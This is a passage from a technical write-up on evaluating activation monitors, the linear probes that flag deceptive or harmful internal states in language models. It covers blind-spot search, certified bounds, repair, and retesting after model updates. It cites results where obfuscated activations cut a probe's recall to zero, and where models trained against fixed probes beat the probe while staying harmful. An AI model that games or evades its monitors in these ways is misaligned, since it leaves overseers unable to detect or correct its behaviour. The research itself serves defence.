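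$$\hat{r}_A - \hat{r}_B = v(r_A - r_B) + (1 - v)(f_A - f_B)$$

If both monitors flag mislabelled states equally often, the last term is zero, and the monitors rank in the same order as they would on correctly labelled states alone. The gap between them still shrinks: with $v = 0.7$, a true gap of 20 percentage points appears as 14. The monitor that responds to the topic of deception came out ahead earlier because it violates this condition.

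To justify a ranking, the builder should check that it holds on natural positives and across several generators, none of which supplied training data for either monitor. Suppose that, of the 30 natural positives, A catches eight that B misses, and B catches one that A misses. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. A small natural sample can therefore support a ranking even when it leaves each monitor's recall very uncertain. The ranking applies to average performance, and finding each monitor's worst failures requires a deliberate search.

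Generated states can also help show whether a monitor is sensitive to one factor, such as language. A builder might generate deceptive states for the same situation in English and French, then compare recall. The comparison is misleading if the generator is worse at French. If $r = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$ in both languages, but $v$ is 0.7 in English and 0.5 in French, measured recall falls from 67% in English to 48% in French, although the monitor is equally good in both. The builder should therefore estimate $v$ separately for each language. It also makes sense to look for the same effect in natural examples of a common state, such as sycophancy in English and French conversations.

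Regression tests, which rerun a fixed set of cases after every change to a system, place the fewest demands on the generator. If a monitor flagged 670 of 1,000 stored states before a software update and 610 after it, the update changed the monitor's behaviour, whatever the states represent. The drop could be an improvement if the 60 states were near misses that the monitor had been wrong to flag, so any such change is a reason to rerun the monitor on the natural positives. To check that the test can detect a fault, the builder can deliberately damage a copy of the monitor, for example by connecting it to the wrong layer, and see whether the count changes. Developers also need to replace the stored states when they retrain the monitored model, because retraining changes its natural activations.

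## Searching for states that a monitor misses

A monitor can have high average recall and still miss one kind of state every time. Suppose that such a blind spot accounts for 0.1% of the probability a generator gives to deceptive states. It lowers recall on generated positives by only 0.1 percentage points, and the chance that 1,000 random samples contain no example of it is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

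The builder would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of drawing even one state from the blind spot. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when an event is much rarer than one in $n$, a sample of $n$ almost always contains none, so it can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. They also warn that rare events can become common in deployment, especially when someone chooses inputs to cause them. If the blind spot grew from 0.1% to half of all deceptive states, recall could fall from 99.9% to 50% with no change to the monitor.

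Pressure to avoid detection could cause such a shift. A generator trained on ordinary text has probably seen few states that appear only under that pressure, and may almost never produce them. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) reduced a harmfulness probe's recall from 100% to 0%. Average recall on random samples is therefore a poor guide to a monitor's worst case, which the builder has to search for deliberately.

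### Searching a distribution for rare events

Nobody appears to have searched a generative model of activations for states that a safety monitor misses. The closest related method, from *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), estimates how often a language model's top prediction will be a particular, very unlikely token. It fits a probability distribution to the model's final activations and searches that distribution instead of possible texts.

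The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one sample in ten reaches a first level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for six levels, the event has a probability of $0.1^6$, or one in a million. At each level, the sampler discards the activations furthest from the event, then copies and varies the rest. It can therefore estimate very small probabilities without drawing millions of independent samples.

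Parulekar and Liu tested the method on events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Methods that searched for input texts often found none that caused the event, so they estimated its probability as zero. The search through activations avoided most of these failures, but its answers depended on the shape of the fitted distribution. With a normal distribution, the loss during tuning was typically about five times as high as with a distribution that gives more weight to extreme values. A GLP used this way would have the same problem, because the estimate would depend on the GLP's accuracy where it has the least data.

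The search may also find activations that don't correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate, and tested only models with one to four layers.

### What to settle before searching

A search for failures needs a limit on which states are allowed. Without one, every linear probe fails, because some vector scores below any threshold. The builder should set this limit, the monitor's threshold and the amount of compute for the search before seeing any results.

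The builder also needs evidence that each state the search finds still has the property in its label. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) explain that a search for handwritten 5s that a classifier gets wrong can gradually turn a 5 into a 6, and 6 is then the correct label. They count an image as a failure only if its original label is still the most probable one.

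Checking a random sample of the allowed set isn't enough, because a search for low scores favours states that have lost the property. Suppose that 5% of the states in a "deceptive" set are really honest, and the monitor correctly gives 90% of those a low score. It also misses 0.1% of the truly deceptive states. Honest states then make up

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.001} \approx 98\%$$

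of all the apparent failures. The builder has to check the failures themselves, using the injections, independent readers and near-miss descriptions that test a state's label.

Finally, the builder should decide what a pass would mean. If 3,000 random samples from the generator contain no failure, then with 95% confidence, failures make up less than about 0.1% of its distribution. A deliberate search that finds nothing gives no such bound, because a better search might find a failure, and only a proof can rule out failures for every state in the set.

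Limiting the search to realistic states does not necessarily make it easier for a monitor to pass. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary worst-case errors of image classifiers usually lie outside the range of natural images, and that errors inside that range are harder to find. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), however, reports higher failure rates inside a generator's approximation of that range than outside it. No one has yet made this comparison for activation monitors.

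### Learning the allowed set from examples

Image researchers have a method for defining a set that nobody can write down as a formula, such as all the ways fog might change a photograph. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020), a generator $g$ learns from pairs of images, where the second is an altered version of the first. It takes an image $x$ and a short vector $z$, called a code, and produces an altered image. The allowed set contains everything the generator can produce from codes up to a certain length:

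$$S(x) = \{g(z, x) : \lVert z \rVert \le \epsilon\}$$

Wong and Kolter propose two tests for such a set. First, the set should contain an image close to each real altered image, including those left out of training. Second, the generator should give real alterations a high probability, because a set of every possible image would also pass the first test. They prove that training a conditional variational autoencoder, one kind of generator, to a low enough loss ensures both properties.

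They then trained classifiers on small photographs with 12 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. The table shows accuracy on test images with real corruptions and on the worst alterations a search found within allowed sets of three different radii. These radii cover the codes of about 25%, 50% and 75% of real alterations.

| Training images | Real corruptions | Worst found, radius 2.7 | Worst found, radius 3.9 | Worst found, radius 10.2 |
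|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real corruptions | 87.7% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the generator | 90.5% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst cases found in the generator's set | 90.3% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The classifier trained on real corruptions performs nearly as well as the others on average, but far worse on the failure cases found by search. Training on worst cases instead of random samples barely changed average accuracy, but raised worst-case accuracy at the largest radius by 12 percentage points. True worst-case accuracy could be lower in every row, since the search may have missed some failures.

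The comparison favours the last two classifiers because they trained on images from the same generator that supplied the worst-case test. On three kinds of corruption left out of training, the classifiers scored 85.0%, 89.6% and 89.9%. Training on generated images therefore improved average accuracy on new corruptions, but there is no equally independent test of the worst-case gains.

To apply this to a monitor, the builder would need pairs of natural activations that share a property. One could come from a report that contradicts a supplied document, and the other from the same report in different words or another language. The generator would learn how such changes move an activation, and the builder could apply the same changes to a confirmed deceptive state to create variants. The builder could then check whether these variants come close to a few natural deceptive states left out of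 training. However, variants learned from changes in wording would differ only in the ways that wording produces, and could easily leave out the changes that pressure to avoid detection would cause.

### From a search to a proof

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) tried to prove that a classifier is right on every image in a learned set. They joined the generator and the classifier into one network and used a verification program to check all codes within the chosen radius at once.

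The program replaces the network with a simpler approximation that allows everything the real network can do, and possibly more. If the approximation never makes a mistake, neither does the real network. A mistake the program finds may exist only in the approximation, so the program refines the approximation around that point and tries again. Researchers have since used this kind of problem to compare verification tools. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark in which a generator slants handwritten digits and a classifier has to recognise them.

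The value of a proof over a learned set depends on the quality of the generator. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a failure is useful even when the generator is at fault, because a person can look at the image and decide whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator produced something unrealistic. Failures in activation space are harder to check, because nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and see whether they represent deception. A complete proof for a generator like the 3.4-billion-parameter GLP for Llama 8B is also probably infeasible for now, because the GLP is far larger than a network that recognises digits.

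### When a nearby state must fail too

A failure on a generated state matters most if the monitor would also miss a state that some input produces. For a linear probe, the builder can sometimes prove this from the distance between the two states. Let $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$ be the score before the sigmoid, $h'$ the generated state and $h$ a reachable one. Nearby states get similar scores, as before. The constant $b$ cancels, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the limit:

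$$|s(h) - s(h')| = |w \cdot (h - h')| \le \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

Suppose that $\lVert w \rVert = 1$, the generated state scores 2 points below the threshold, and a reachable deceptive state is at distance 1.5 from it. The reachable state's score can be at most 1.5 points higher, which is still 0.5 below the threshold, so the monitor misses it too. If the distance were 3, the reachable state could score up to 1 point above the threshold, and the bound would not show whether the monitor misses it.

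The bound is useless whenever $\lVert w \rVert$ times the distance is at least the gap to the threshold, which may happen often. In *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), the activations of unrelated prompts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama differ by an average angle of 34.6 degrees. Two activations of length $R$ at that angle are $2R\sin(17.3°)$ apart, or about $0.6R$. With $R = 50$ and $\lVert w \rVert = 1$, the bound allows the score to change by about 30 points. For the bound to be useful, a generated state therefore has to be much closer to a reachable state than unrelated prompts are to each other.

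The actual change in score is usually much smaller than the bound. In 4,096 dimensions, moving a distance of 30 in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.5. But after a search for low scores, the difference between the generated state and a natural one may not be random, because the search could have found the generator errors that lower the score most.

The distance may also be unknown, and Mishra and colleagues leave this question open for steered states. The reachable state must also have the same property as the synthetic one, or a low score is not a mistake. If the builder already has a reachable deceptive state, running the monitor on it is simpler than calculating a bound.

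The same inequality can also prove that a linear probe catches every state in a simple set. Suppose that the allowed changes are combinations of a few directions, the columns of a matrix $V$, so that the set contains $h + Vz$ for every $\lVert z \rVert \le \epsilon$. The lowest score in the set is then

$$s(h) - \epsilon\,\lVert V^\top w \rVert$$

Suppose two directions satisfy $w \cdot v_1 = 0.6$ and $w \cdot v_2 = 0.8$, so the length of $V^\top w$ is 1. For $\epsilon = 1.5$, a state that scores 2 points above the threshold stays at least 0.5 above it throughout the set. Calculating this bound requires no search, but the builder still has to justify the choice of directions.

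### Repairing the monitor

The builder can add the missed states to the training data after confirming their labels. Testing on the same states afterwards would show only that the monitor had learned them, so the builder should run a new search and keep some kinds of failure out of training. Retraining may fix one kind of failure without affecting the others, just as the probes that Checkervarty trained on one kind of conversation sometimes did poorly on other kinds.

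The fresh test should also include a different search method. Wu and Hilton note that training on failures from one method usually gives only weak protection against failures that another method finds. A monitor that does well against one search could therefore have adapted only to that search.

David and colleagues found that small variations in text that left the user's intent unchanged lowered a probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, a loss of 12 percentage points. Training on varied text reduced the loss only to 3.7 points, but it fell to 0.6 points when the probe read an activation a few tokens later. A builder should therefore check whether the monitor is reading activations at the right token before adding more examples.

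New positives close to honest states can also make a probe flag more honest states. After every repair, the builder should set the threshold again on natural negatives and measure recall at that threshold.

A monitor also needs retesting when the monitored model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, changed the models, and tested the old probes on the new activations. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of the tests after fine-tuning, but in only 0.8–3.3% after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely. Retraining the probes on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there in a different form.

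AUROC can stay almost unchanged, however, while the false positive rate at a fixed threshold rises sharply. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept the probe and its threshold fixed while the model changed. In the worst case, an ordinary update raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. In the first nine of these, resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts returned the rate to its target. A repaired monitor therefore needs a new test at its actual threshold after each update.

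### When developers train the model against a probe

Developers sometimes use a probe's score to train the model it monitors. This changes the model's internal states much more directly than an ordinary update does, because it rewards activations that the probe scores as acceptable.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) compares probes that stay fixed during this training with probes that the researchers keep updating. With fixed probes, the models learned to bring the probe's part of the training loss down to zero but still scored above 0.40 on a measure of harmful responses, so a builder who looked only at the probe would have thought the problem was solved.

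Continuously updated probes worked much better. They reduced harmful responses and raised a reasoning model's honesty score on MASK from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New linear probes trained on the finished models reached AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as probes for the original models. Training against a probe therefore doesn't have to remove the information that a later monitor needs.

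One limit of these results is that the models trained against harmfulness probes almost never refused a request outright, and often changed the subject or produced broken text instead. The AUROCs for dishonesty come from instructed deception, which may look different inside the model from deception that serves the model's own aims. The paper leaves open whether the method would still work under stronger optimisation.

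An activation generator built before this training would also be out of date. The builder would have to retrain it on the new model, define a new allowed set and search again, preferably with a monitor that was not used to train the model. A confirmed failure in that search would reveal a gap in the monitor, even if the generator assigned the state a very low probability. If the search found no failures, that would be evidence only about the states in that set, for that version of the model.
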